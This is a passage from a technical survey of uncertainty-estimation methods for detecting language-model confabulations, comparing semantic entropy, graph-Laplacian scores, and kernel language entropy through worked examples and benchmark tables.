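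Some researchers therefore loosen the rule. Lin and colleagues merge two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, even if "neutral" is the most probable label. For a separate experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues required only that one answer entail the other and neither contradict the other. That rule would merge the two BSkyB answers, but it would also merge any vague answer with any specific answer consistent with it, which could hide real disagreement.

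### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. For the largest model they drew ten samples per question, and an answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Their main rival was *length-normalised entropy*, which uses the same token probabilities, corrected for length, but does not group the answers. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

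| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised entropy | Number of semantic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| CoQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Grouping answers by meaning gave semantic entropy a small lead over length-normalised entropy. On CoQA, the lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.002 when an answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct. Kuhn and colleagues considered that standard too strict for CoQA, where a good answer can take many forms. On TriviaQA, the lead was at least 0.02 under every correctness rule they tried. The faulty formula and the bugs probably made semantic entropy look weaker than it was.

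The plain count of clusters did surprisingly well on TriviaQA, where it averaged 3.89 for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA the averages were only 1.77 and 1.27, so most questions must have produced one or two clusters, and many would tie. The 2023 version of semantic entropy could break some of these ties, because it gives a single cluster a score that depends on the answers' probabilities. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA on CoQA, the count had an AUARC of 67.6%, against 78.8% for semantic entropy and 62.5% for random rejection. Answers to harder questions spread over more clusters. With Llama-3.1-70B, *SeSE* (2025) found six or more clusters on about 30% of SQuAD questions.

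The *Nature* experiments covered more ground. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open and SVAMP. The models answered in full sentences. Besides entropy without grouping, there were two other rivals. *P(True)* shows a model its own sampled answers and reads off the probability it assigns to one of them being true. *Embedding regression* trains a simple classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether its answer will be right. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

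| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

This is much stronger evidence than the 2023 results. Semantic entropy leads by about 0.09 and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Longer answers probably explain part of the improvement over plain entropy, since there are many more ways to state the same fact in a full sentence than in one word.

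Embedding regression can in principle learn to detect any kind of error, including consistent ones, yet semantic entropy outperformed it. Farquhar and colleagues took this to suggest that confabulations made up a large part of the models' errors. That inference is weaker than the result, because each dataset supplied only 400 training questions and the embedding classifier may simply have been poor.

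They wrote that any NLI system could do the job. They used GPT-3.5 for sentences because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters, and DeBERTa for the short claims in the biography experiment because it gave a higher AUROC on the training data. A later comparison on questions about images suggests that the choice of model can matter little. In *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026), replacing a small DeBERTa model with a 7-billion-parameter language model raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.745 to 0.765 on one dataset and from 0.775 to 0.786 on another.

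The models in these two papers are now old, but researchers still use semantic entropy as a baseline. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) compared it with methods based on token probabilities and on the confidence that models state in words, using GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. No family of methods was best at both ranking answers and calibration.

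### The case against hard clusters

Semantic entropy puts every answer in exactly one cluster, which is called hard clustering. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this as the strongest assumption a method can make about how answers relate. It requires that any two answers either mean the same thing or don't, and that sameness is transitive.

Sameness of meaning is transitive, but an NLI model's outputs need not be. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this in their appendix, and noted that the clusters can therefore depend on the order in which the program processes the answers. For example, suppose three sampled answers to the BSkyB question are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "15 June 1998", and the program uses the looser rule from the biography experiment. The year is compatible with both dates, but the dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, both dates join its cluster,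 so the score is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, the year joins its cluster but "15 June 1998" starts a new one, so the score for the same three answers is 0.637.

One remedy is to compare every pair of answers and put any linked by a chain of matches in the same cluster, as *HEDGE* (2025) does for answers about images. The order of comparison then doesn't affect the clusters, but one false match can join two large ones. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) instead uses spectral clustering, which groups answers based on all the similarities between them, to try to reduce the effect of individual errors.

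Another objection is that clusters discard degrees of similarity. Lin and colleagues point out that "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones when the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, but hard clustering must put them either in the same cluster or in different ones. It also treats all disagreements alike, so three answers of "1998" and two of "1999" get the same score, 0.673, as three of "1998" and two of "1066". It ignores differences within a cluster too, and an entailment that the NLI model rated barely more likely than not counts as much as a near-certain one. Aichberger and colleagues, who used hard clusters themselves, conceded that such clusters might be too strict. Graded methods, such as the one in *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), keep this information.

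How much the loss matters depends on the question. If someone needs the year of a treaty, an answer that is off by one year is still wrong, and there is little reason to penalize it less than one that is off by centuries. Degrees of similarity are more useful when the NLI model's verdict is borderline, because flipping that verdict can split a hard cluster in two but changes a graded score only slightly.

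### The case for them

People can read clusters directly. A score of 0.673 comes with a list of three Canberra answers and two Sydney answers, so a user can see where the samples disagree. If the score is wrong, the user can usually find the reason in the list. The BSkyB and encephalitis errors are both easy to understand from the groups alone, and each points to a possible fix, such as a looser rule for dates or a better NLI model for medical terms. A graded score blends all the pairwise similarities, so it is harder to trace a bad result to one faulty comparison.

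Kuhn and colleagues accepted that their clustering algorithm was not strictly transitive, but reported that when they read the clusters, the groupings were usually clear-cut and the problem made no noticeable difference. The clusters they read were of short answers to trivia and reading-comprehension questions, where two replies rarely partly agree. For other uses, Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend checking some real examples before relying on the method.

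## How do graph-Laplacian scores measure disagreement?

Hard clustering treats every pair of answers as either the same or different. Lin and colleagues proposed three scores that use degrees of similarity instead. They represent the answers to a question as a graph, a set of points (*nodes*) connected by lines (*edges*). Each answer is a node, and each edge has a weight equal to the similarity of the two answers it joins. Answers that agree therefore form strongly connected groups, with weak or no edges between groups that disagree. The *graph Laplacian*, a matrix computed from these weights, shows how close the graph is to splitting into separate groups.

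### From similarities to a Laplacian

An NLI model may find that answer $i$ entails answer $j$ more strongly than $j$ entails $i$. Lin and colleagues therefore average the two directions, which makes the similarity matrix symmetric:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij} + S_{ji}}{2}.$$

The *degree* of an answer is the sum of its row in $W$, including its similarity of 1 to itself:

$$d_i = \sum_j W_{ij}.$$

An answer that resembles many others has a high degree. The degree matrix $D$ has these sums on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and the Laplacian is

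$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $D^{-1/2}$ on both sides divides each $W_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, which stops large groups from outweighing small ones.

The number of disconnected groups in the graph equals the number of eigenvalues of $L$ that are zero. When a matrix multiplies one of its *eigenvectors*, the result is the same vector times a number, called the *eigenvalue*. For $n$ answers, $L$ has $n$ eigenvalues, none of them negative.

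This standard theorem follows from an identity that holds for any vector $f$ with one entry per answer. Divide each entry by the square root of that answer's degree and call the result $g_i = f_i/\sqrt{d_i}$. Then

$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} (g_i - g_j)^2.$$

If $f$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, the left side is zero. No term in the sum on the right can be negative, so every term must also be zero. Any two answers with nonzero similarity must therefore have the same value of $g$. This makes $g$ constant within each connected group, but its value can be chosen independently for each group, so each group contributes one independent eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

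### The eigenvalue, degree and eccentricity scores

NLI models rarely output a probability of exactly zero, so in practice all the answers have some link and only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. If the links between two groups are weak, however, a second eigenvalue will be close to zero. The *eigenvalue score*, EigV, gives partial credit for such near misses:

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k),$$

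where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0 adds one whole group to the score, an eigenvalue of 0.7 adds 0.3 of a group, and eigenvalues above 1 add nothing. EigV is thus a graded version of the number of semantic sets. Lin and colleagues show it for two trivia questions with ten sampled answers each. Asked which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in, the model gave answers with two or three meanings, and EigV was slightly above 2. Asked what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, it gave more varied answers, and EigV was almost 6.

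The *degree score*, Deg, needs no eigenvalues. It is one minus the average entry of $W$:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}, \qquad C_{\text{Deg}}(s_i) = \frac{d_i}{n}.$$

The second formula gives a confidence score for answer $s_i$, namely its average similarity to all the samples, itself included.

The *eccentricity score*, Ecc, uses the eigenvectors to place the answers in a space. It takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, $u_1, \dots, u_k$, and gives answer $j$ the coordinates $v_j = (u_{1j}, \dots, u_{kj})$, which reduces each answer to $k$ numbers. Similar answers land close together. If $\bar{v}$ is the average position, then

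$$U_{\text{Ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_j \lVert v_j - \bar{v} \rVert^2}, \qquad C_{\text{Ecc}}(s_j) = -\lVert v_j - \bar{v} \rVert.$$

A question's uncertainty score rises as its answers spread out, and each answer's confidence score falls with its distance from the centre of the answers.

### The five Australian answers

Suppose the similarity function gives 1 to any two answers that name the same city and some value $c$ to any two that name different cities. With three answers for Canberra and two for Sydney, the matrix is

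$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & c & c \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & c & c \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & c & c \\ c & c & c & 1 & 1 \\ c & c & c & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An ideal similarity function has $c = 0$, so each Canberra answer has degree 3 and each Sydney answer has degree 2. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so EigV is 2, the number of groups. The entries of $W$ add up to 13 out of a possible 25, so Deg is $12/25 = 0.48$. The confidence scores from Deg are 0.6 for each Canberra answer and 0.4 for each Sydney answer.

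For Ecc, the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero place all the Canberra answers at about (0.58, 0) and all the Sydney answers at about (0, 0.71). The average position is (0.35, 0.28). Each Canberra answer is 0.37 from this average and each Sydney answer is 0.55 from it, so the Canberra answers again get more confidence. The squared distances of all the answers add to 1, so Ecc is 1.

The three scores respond differently to the sizes of the groups. The following values assume an ideal similarity function, and one eigenvector per group for Ecc:

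| Group sizes | EigV | Ecc | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 |

EigV and Ecc depend only on the number of groups, so a single stray answer gets the same score as an even split. Deg, like semantic entropy, rises as the groups become more equal in size. With clean groups, Deg is the probability that two answers drawn with replacement from the five disagree.

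### How inflated similarity hides disagreement

"The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" share a topic and most of their words, and many similarity functions would rate them well above zero. As $c$ rises, the disagreement fades from the scores:

| Similarity $c$ between the two cities | EigV | Deg | Deg confidence, Canberra | Deg confidence, Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
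| 0 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.048 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Every row uses the same answers. At $c = 0.9$, the number of groups estimated by EigV is barely above one, and the confidence scores are only slightly higher for the majority answers than for the others.

Inflation can make a detector rank questions in the wrong order because real similarity functions score paraphrases below 1. If paraphrases always scored exactly 1, inflation would do no harm, since a detector only has to rank questions correctly. Suppose all five answers to another question mean the same thing and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. Deg is then 0.08 and EigV is 1.09. Both are higher than the scores for the split between Canberra and Sydney at $c = 0.9$, so the detector would rate unanimous answers as more uncertain than contradictory ones.

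Ecc fails more abruptly. With two eigenvectors it equals 1 for every $c$ below 1, because the eigenvectors always put the Canberra answers at one point and the Sydney answers at another. But Lin and colleagues keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a cut-off, which they choose between 0.4 and 0.9. At $c = 0.5$ the second eigenvalue is 0.68, so a cut-off of 0.7 keeps the second eigenvector and Ecc is 1, while a cut-off of 0.6 removes it and Ecc falls to 0.03. A small change in similarity that moves the eigenvalue across the cut-off can therefore change Ecc as sharply as a changed verdict changes semantic entropy.

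### The experiments of 2023

Lin and colleagues tested the scores on answers from LLaMA, LLaMA2, OPT and GPT-3.5, all now old models. They drew 20 answers to each question from TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions. Before each test they set aside 1,000 random questions to tune the Ecc cut-off and a temperature for the NLI model, and they repeated the procedure ten times. The scores need no training, but this tuning requires some labelled questions.

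The table gives the AUARC, in percent, for predicting the share of a question's sampled answers that are right. The three graph scores here use the probability of entailment as the similarity.

| Method | LLaMA, TriviaQA | LLaMA2, TriviaQA | LLaMA, CoQA | LLaMA, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 61.2 | 76.2 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| P(True) | 65.0 | 82.5 | 64.0 | 24.7 |
| Number of semantic sets | 78.8 | 91.4 | 67.6 | 28.2 |
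| Semantic entropy | 79.2 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 36.0 |
| Ecc | 84.7 | 93.1 | 80.6 | 40.4 |
| EigV | 85.0 | 93.1 | 81.3 | 40.4 |
| Deg | 85.3 | 93.1 | 81.5 | 41.1 |
| Perfect ranking | 87.0 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 47.7 |

Deg scored within two points of a perfect ranking for LLaMA on TriviaQA. Rejecting the more uncertain half of the questions raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

EigV outperformed the number of semantic sets by almost 14 points on CoQA and 12 on Natural Questions, which is the best evidence here that degrees of similarity matter. Both scores estimate how many meanings the answers have, using the same NLI model. Part of the gap may come from the many ties that a plain count produces.

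Deg also beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset that Lin and colleagues tested, even though semantic entropy used token probabilities. One of those eight leads was only 0.03 points, and semantic entropy won for LLaMA2 on TriviaQA. Lin and colleagues took semantic entropy from Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 paper, whose formula and code contained errors. A corrected version might have narrowed the gap.

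The confidence scores were better than the uncertainty scores at predicting whether a particular answer was right. For LLaMA on Natural Questions, Deg confidence had an AUARC of 46.5%, against 40.4% for EigV, which gives every answer to a question the same score. For LLaMA2 on TriviaQA, switching to confidence gained almost nothing, because the switch would have raised even a perfect detector's AUARC only from 96.5% to 96.9%. LLaMA2's 20 answers to a trivia question must usually have been nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

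### Why entailment beat contradiction

Lin and colleagues computed each score with three similarity functions: the probability of entailment, one minus the probability of contradiction, and the Jaccard measure of word overlap. They found that this choice generally mattered more than the choice among EigV, Deg and Ecc. The AUARCs for LLaMA on Natural Questions show the pattern:

| Similarity function | EigV | Ecc | Deg |
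|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 40.4 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Word overlap | 40.1 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Absence of contradiction | 37.0 | 34.3 | 37.3 |

With entailment, the three scores perform within 0.7 points of each other. Using the absence of contradiction instead lowers their performance by three to six points.

One of their examples suggests why. The question is why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the reference answer is "close quarters and poor hygiene". The model's samples included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These guesses are unrelated, but none contradicts another, so a similarity based on the absence of contradiction is close to 1 for every pair and EigV is low. None of the guesses entails another either, so a similarity based on entailment is near 0 and EigV is high. In terms of the worked example, using the absence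 of contradiction makes $c$ large whenever answers are unrelated but not contradictory.

The two functions differ less on questions that ask for a single name or date, where different answers usually contradict each other. Entailment was usually the best choice across the four models. An exception was GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, where EigV with the absence of contradiction had the highest AUARC, 75.5%, although its lead over entailment was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

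Word overlap did surprisingly well, given how badly it handles the Australian answers. With word overlap, answer 4, a full sentence naming Sydney, gets a Deg confidence of 0.43 because it shares most of its words with answer 3, while the short correct answers 1 and 2 get only 0.33. But most questions in Natural Questions have short factual answers, which can be worded in only a few ways, so answers that agree often share words.

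### Edges with a direction

Averaging the two directions of entailment discards information. The answer "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail the full date. An ideal NLI model would score these directions 1 and 0, giving the pair an average similarity of 0.5. Two answers would also get 0.5 if the model assigned a probability of 0.5 to entailment in each direction.

Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, keep the two directions as separate edges. They also add word overlap to each edge's weight. Their matrix $A$ is no longer symmetric, so they use a different Laplacian,

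$$L_{\text{rw}} = I - D_{\text{out}}^{-1} A,$$

where $D_{\text{out}}$ contains the row sums of $A$. Each row of $D_{\text{out}}^{-1} A$ adds up to 1, and one can read it as the probabilities of stepping from one answer to each of the others in a random walk. The score then adds up eigenvalues by the EigV formula.

If every similarity is the same in both directions, this Laplacian has the same eigenvalues as $L$, so any difference comes from one-way entailment. For example, without the word-overlap term, the year and the date have an EigV of 1.33 on the symmetric graph and 1.5 on the directed graph, while a pair of coin tosses stays at 1.33. The directed graph distinguishes the two pairs, but it gives the compatible pair the higher uncertainty score, and a user would want the opposite.

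Da and colleagues also had Llama 3 rewrite each answer as a full claim before comparison, because short answers often depend on the question for their meaning. This second change may matter as much as the first. For a question about how many students became heroes, the sampled answers included "These three" and a list of three names. Llama 3 rewrote both as sentences stating that three students became heroes, which an NLI model can recognise as agreeing.

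They averaged each of the older scores with the new one, after putting both on a common scale. On GPT-3.5's answers to CoQA, this raised the AUROC of the number of semantic sets from 0.510 to 0.666. Entailment-based EigV rose only from 0.677 to 0.681, and entailment-based Deg from 0.676 to 0.680. The scores that had been weak gained the most, as one would expect from averaging them with a stronger one.

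### Denser graphs and stars

Two papers led by Zhaoye Li build on Deg, which measures something close to the opposite of a graph's density. The *density* of a graph is the total weight of its edges divided by the largest total possible. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models through Semantic Graph Density*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities of the answers to adjust how much each edge counts. They prove that Deg is a special case of their score. With Llama 3.1 8B, their score improved on the best competing method by 1.52% in AUROC on CoQA and by 1.22% in AUARC on TriviaQA. These gains are small, and the score is no longer black-box because it needs the answers' probabilities.

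Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Black-box LLMs via Star Graphs Connectivity*, return to text alone. They rate one target answer and ignore how the other samples compare with each other. The target is the centre of a star, and an edge joins it to each of $M$ other answers, with the average probability of entailment $s_i$ as its weight. They propose three confidence scores:

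- the density of the star, which is the average of the weights $s_i$;
- the largest eigenvalue of the star's weight matrix, which works out to $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$;
- the largest eigenvalue of the unnormalised Laplacian, $D - W$.

In the Australian example with $c = 0$, a Canberra answer agrees with two of the four others and a Sydney answer with one. For Canberra and Sydney respectively, the density is 0.5 and 0.25, the second score is 1.41 and 1, and the third is 3 and 2. All three scores are higher for the majority answer, but they differ in how they treat borderline similarities. Because the second score squares the weights, one perfect match and one complete mismatch count for more than two half matches, although the average weight is the same.

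Li, Chen and colleagues tested five models on BioASQ, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They generated ten answers per question with diverse beam search, a procedure that deliberately makes answers differ, and used the first as the target. GPT-4 decided whether it was right. For two of the models, the AUROCs averaged over the four datasets were:

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen1.5 32B |
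|---|---|---|
| EigV | 0.673 | 0.715 |
| Directed entailment graph | 0.698 | 0.741 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| Deg | 0.719 | 0.754 |
| Star, density | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| Star, weight matrix | 0.781 | 0.812 |
| Star, Laplacian | 0.776 | 0.812 |

Da and colleagues' directed graph outperformed EigV on every dataset for both models, but Deg, which only averages similarities, outperformed both methods in every case.

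The star scores beat Deg by a wide margin, but the star shape probably accounts for little of the gap. The density score is the target's average similarity to the other answers. The confidence version of Deg is the same average but includes the target's similarity to itself, so the two would rank targets identically over the same set of answers. The Deg in this comparison must therefore be the uncertainty score for the whole question. The result is best read as new support, on newer models, for Lin and colleagues' finding that a confidence score is a better guide than an uncertainty score to whether a particular answer is right. The more elaborate second and third scores improved on the plain average by less than 0.01.

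### Groups within groups

The scores so far use a single level of grouping, whereas *SeSE* uses groups nested inside larger groups. For example, the samples might split between two countries, and then between several cities within each country.

SeSE starts with a directed graph whose edge weights are the probability of entailment plus half the probability of "neutral". Dividing each weight by its row sum turns the graph into a random walk. SeSE then searches for the tree of nested answer groups with the lowest *structural entropy*, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe each step of the walk using the tree as a codebook. This minimum entropy is the uncertainty score. A good tree shortens the description much more when the answers have a regular structure than when they are disordered.

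The paper includes a proof that SeSE generalises semantic entropy, but the proof constructs a special graph whose nodes are whole clusters. The program scores a graph whose nodes are individual answers, so the link between the two measures is weaker than it sounds.

On five question-answering datasets, SeSE had a higher average AUROC than the competing methods for each of four models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.63 for semantic entropy, 0.65 for semantic graph density, 0.69 for kernel language entropy (a graded version of semantic entropy) and 0.73 for SeSE. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the tree. The experiment description lists both a DeBERTa model and GPT-5 mini as SeSE's entailment judge, while semantic graph density and kernel language entropy used DeBERTa. If SeSE had the stronger judge, part of its lead may come from the judge rather than the tree.

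An ablation separates the effects better, because it changes one component at a time. Averaged over five models, the AUROCs were:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full SeSE | 0.802 |
| Degree score in place of structural entropy | 0.790 |
| Eigenvalue score in place of structural entropy | 0.771 |
| Eccentricity score in place of structural entropy | 0.678 |
| SeSE on an undirected graph | 0.770 |
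| SeSE with the weak edges left in | 0.742 |

Replacing the tree with a simple degree score reduced performance by only 0.012. Leaving in the many edges with weights near zero reduced it by 0.060, and averaging the two directions of entailment reduced it by 0.032. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, how the program computed similarities mattered more than how it summarised them, as long as the summary was not Ecc. The user must also choose the tree's height. Two levels worked best on two datasets and three levels on the other three.

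### Graphs of implication and contradiction

Semantic entropy is too high when some answers give a year and others give a compatible date, and the directed Laplacian does not solve this problem. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with *logical graph uncertainty*, which starts with the same clusters as semantic entropy, then uses one-way entailment and contradiction, which semantic entropy ignores.

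The program draws an arrow from each cluster to every more general cluster that it entails. A cluster that no other cluster entails is a *root*, meaning one of the most specific claims among the samples. Each root receives its own probability plus that of every cluster it entails. After rescaling these totals to add up to 1, the program takes their entropy, $H$, and multiplies it by a penalty for contradiction:

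$$U = (1 + q)\,H,$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other.

Suppose three samples about the launch of BSkyB's digital service say "1998" and two say "1 October 1998". The date is the only root and collects all the probability, so the score is zero, whereas discrete semantic entropy is 0.673. If there are instead three samples, "1998", "1 October 1998" and "15 June 1998", both dates are roots, and each collects its own third of the probability plus the year's third. These shares rescale to a half each, so $H = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The dates contradict each other, so $q = 1$ and the score is 1.386.

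Dong and colleagues state that the score reduces to semantic entropy when no answer implies another. Under their formula, this is true only if no answers contradict each other either. In the Australian example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" contradict each other, so the score is 1.346, twice the semantic entropy.

The rule for collecting probability can miss an unreliable answer. If four samples give "in the 1990s" and one gives "15 June 1998", the single date is the only root and the score is again zero. The model named a date in only one of five attempts and could easily have invented it, yet the score would give no warning even if the user received that date as the answer.

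Across eight models and four datasets, logical graph uncertainty ranked first on average. It had the best value in about half of the 96 combinations of model, dataset and metric. The AUROCs for Falcon-7B-instruct were:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Logical graph uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
| SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| BioASQ | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.726 |
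| Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.752 |

The gains over semantic entropy tended to be larger where more questions had answers that implied one another (correlation 0.57), which fits the explanation that the arrows supply the extra information. Such questions made up an average of 64% of TriviaQA and 93% of SQuAD. The NLI model was also fairly consistent. Its entailments were transitive in 97.0% of the cases checked, and its contradictions held in both directions in 92.8%.

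The lead over kernel language entropy is much smaller, between 0.002 and 0.020, and each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05. Dong and colleagues did not compare against Deg, so their results do not show whether the logical graph improves on a plain average of similarities.

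## What do kernels and graded similarities add?

The graph scores keep the degrees of similarity that semantic entropy discards, but Deg is an average and EigV is a soft count, so neither is an entropy. Nikitin and colleagues combined the two approaches in *kernel language entropy*, which computes an entropy directly from graded similarities.

### Kernel language entropy, step by step

A *kernel* here is a symmetric matrix of similarities with no negative eigenvalues. The method builds one from the sampled answers and measures how its eigenvalues are spread:

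1. An NLI model judges every pair of answers in both directions. Each verdict counts 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the edge weight $W_{ij}$ is the sum of the two. Two answers that entail each other therefore have a weight of 2.
2. The program computes the Laplacian $L = D - W$, where $D$ holds the row sums of $W$. Unlike Lin and colleagues' version, this one does not divide by the degrees.
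3. It turns the Laplacian into a *heat kernel*, $K = e^{-tL}$. One can picture warming a single answer and letting the heat flow along the edges for a time $t$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the share of answer $i$'s heat that has reached answer $j$.
4. It divides each $K_{ij}$ by $n\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$. Every diagonal entry becomes $1/n$, so the diagonal adds up to 1, a property called *unit trace*.
5. The uncertainty score is the *von Neumann entropy* of the scaled kernel,

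$$\text{VNE}(K) = -\text{Tr}(K \log K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues.

After the scaling, the eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the formula can use them like probabilities. If all the answers agree, one eigenvalue dominates and the entropy is low. The measure comes from quantum physics, where it describes how mixed a system's state is.

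Nikitin and colleagues also tried the *Matérn kernel*, $(2\nu/\kappa^2 \, I + L)^{-\nu}$, which has two settings instead of the heat kernel's one and approaches it as $\nu$ grows. The heat kernel did better overall.

### The five answers again

For the answers about Australia, this example uses the default $t = 0.3$ and gives full agreement a weight of 1 instead of 2, to keep the 0-to-1 scale of the earlier examples. Heat flows only between answers that name the same city. Each Canberra answer keeps 60% of its heat and passes about 20% to each of the other two, while each Sydney answer keeps 77% and passes 23% to the other. The scaled kernel has eigenvalues of 0.33, 0.26, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13, and their entropy is 1.53 nats.

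The table compares this with three other sets of five answers. In the second row, some samples give only the year of BSkyB's digital launch and others give the full date, so the full date entails the year, but the reverse direction is neutral.

| Answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel entropy, full agreement = 1 | Kernel entropy, full agreement = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
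| Three "1998", two "1 October 1998" | 0.67 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| Three Canberra, two Sydney | 0.67 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Five that contradict each other | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

With full agreement set to 1, the scores occupy a narrow range, from 1.35 to 1.61 ($\ln 5$). This doesn't affect AUROC or AUARC, which depend only on the order of the questions. But it means that a score of 1.35 cannot be read as "fairly uncertain", and that scores from different numbers of samples are not comparable.

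The range depends on $t$, and doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $t$. At $t = 0$ no heat flows and every question scores $\ln n$. If the groups have no links between them, the score approaches their discrete semantic entropy as $t$ grows, which is 0.67 for the Canberra–Sydney split. But real graphs usually have some weak link between groups, so at large enough $t$ heat crosses it and the score falls to zero, however much the answers disagree. Nikitin and colleagues therefore chose $t$ by adding edges to artificial graphs and rejecting values at which the entropy collapsed too early. This method needs no labelled questions and worked about as well as tuning on labelled ones.

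### What the generalisation theorem covers

Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any set of clusters there is a kernel whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy. In their construction, the entry for every pair of answers in cluster $C$ is $p(C)/m$, where $m$ is the number of answers in the cluster, and the entry for pairs in different clusters is zero. For the Australian answers, with each cluster's probability set to its share of the samples, every same-city entry is $0.6/3 = 0.4/2 = 0.2$. The only nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67.

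The reverse does not hold, because semantic entropy gives the second and third rows of the table the same score, whereas kernel language entropy rates the compatible dates as less uncertain than the contradictory cities. But the theorem only shows that a suitable kernel exists. The experiments use a different kernel, the heat kernel, and nothing guarantees that it ranks questions better than semantic entropy does.

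It can rank them worse. Suppose five answers are unrelated guesses, each judged neutral towards the others. Under the published weights every edge is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so the score is 1.35, barely above the 1.33 of the Canberra–Sydney split. Discrete semantic entropy gives 1.61 and 0.67 for the same two cases, a much wider gap. Half credit for neutral verdicts helps when answers differ only in detail, but it hides disagreement when a model is guessing at an open-ended question.

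The graded similarities are also coarse. The program reduces each NLI prediction to a single label, so an edge can have only five weights: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. Nikitin and colleagues tested versions that used the NLI model's probabilities instead, but these performed no better.

### How much did the kernel improve detection?

The original experiments covered 60 combinations of model and dataset. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The datasets were the five that Farquhar and colleagues used. For the two largest tuned models the AUROCs were:

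| Dataset | Llama 2 70B, semantic entropy | Llama 2 70B, heat kernel | Falcon 40B, semantic entropy | Falcon 40B, heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

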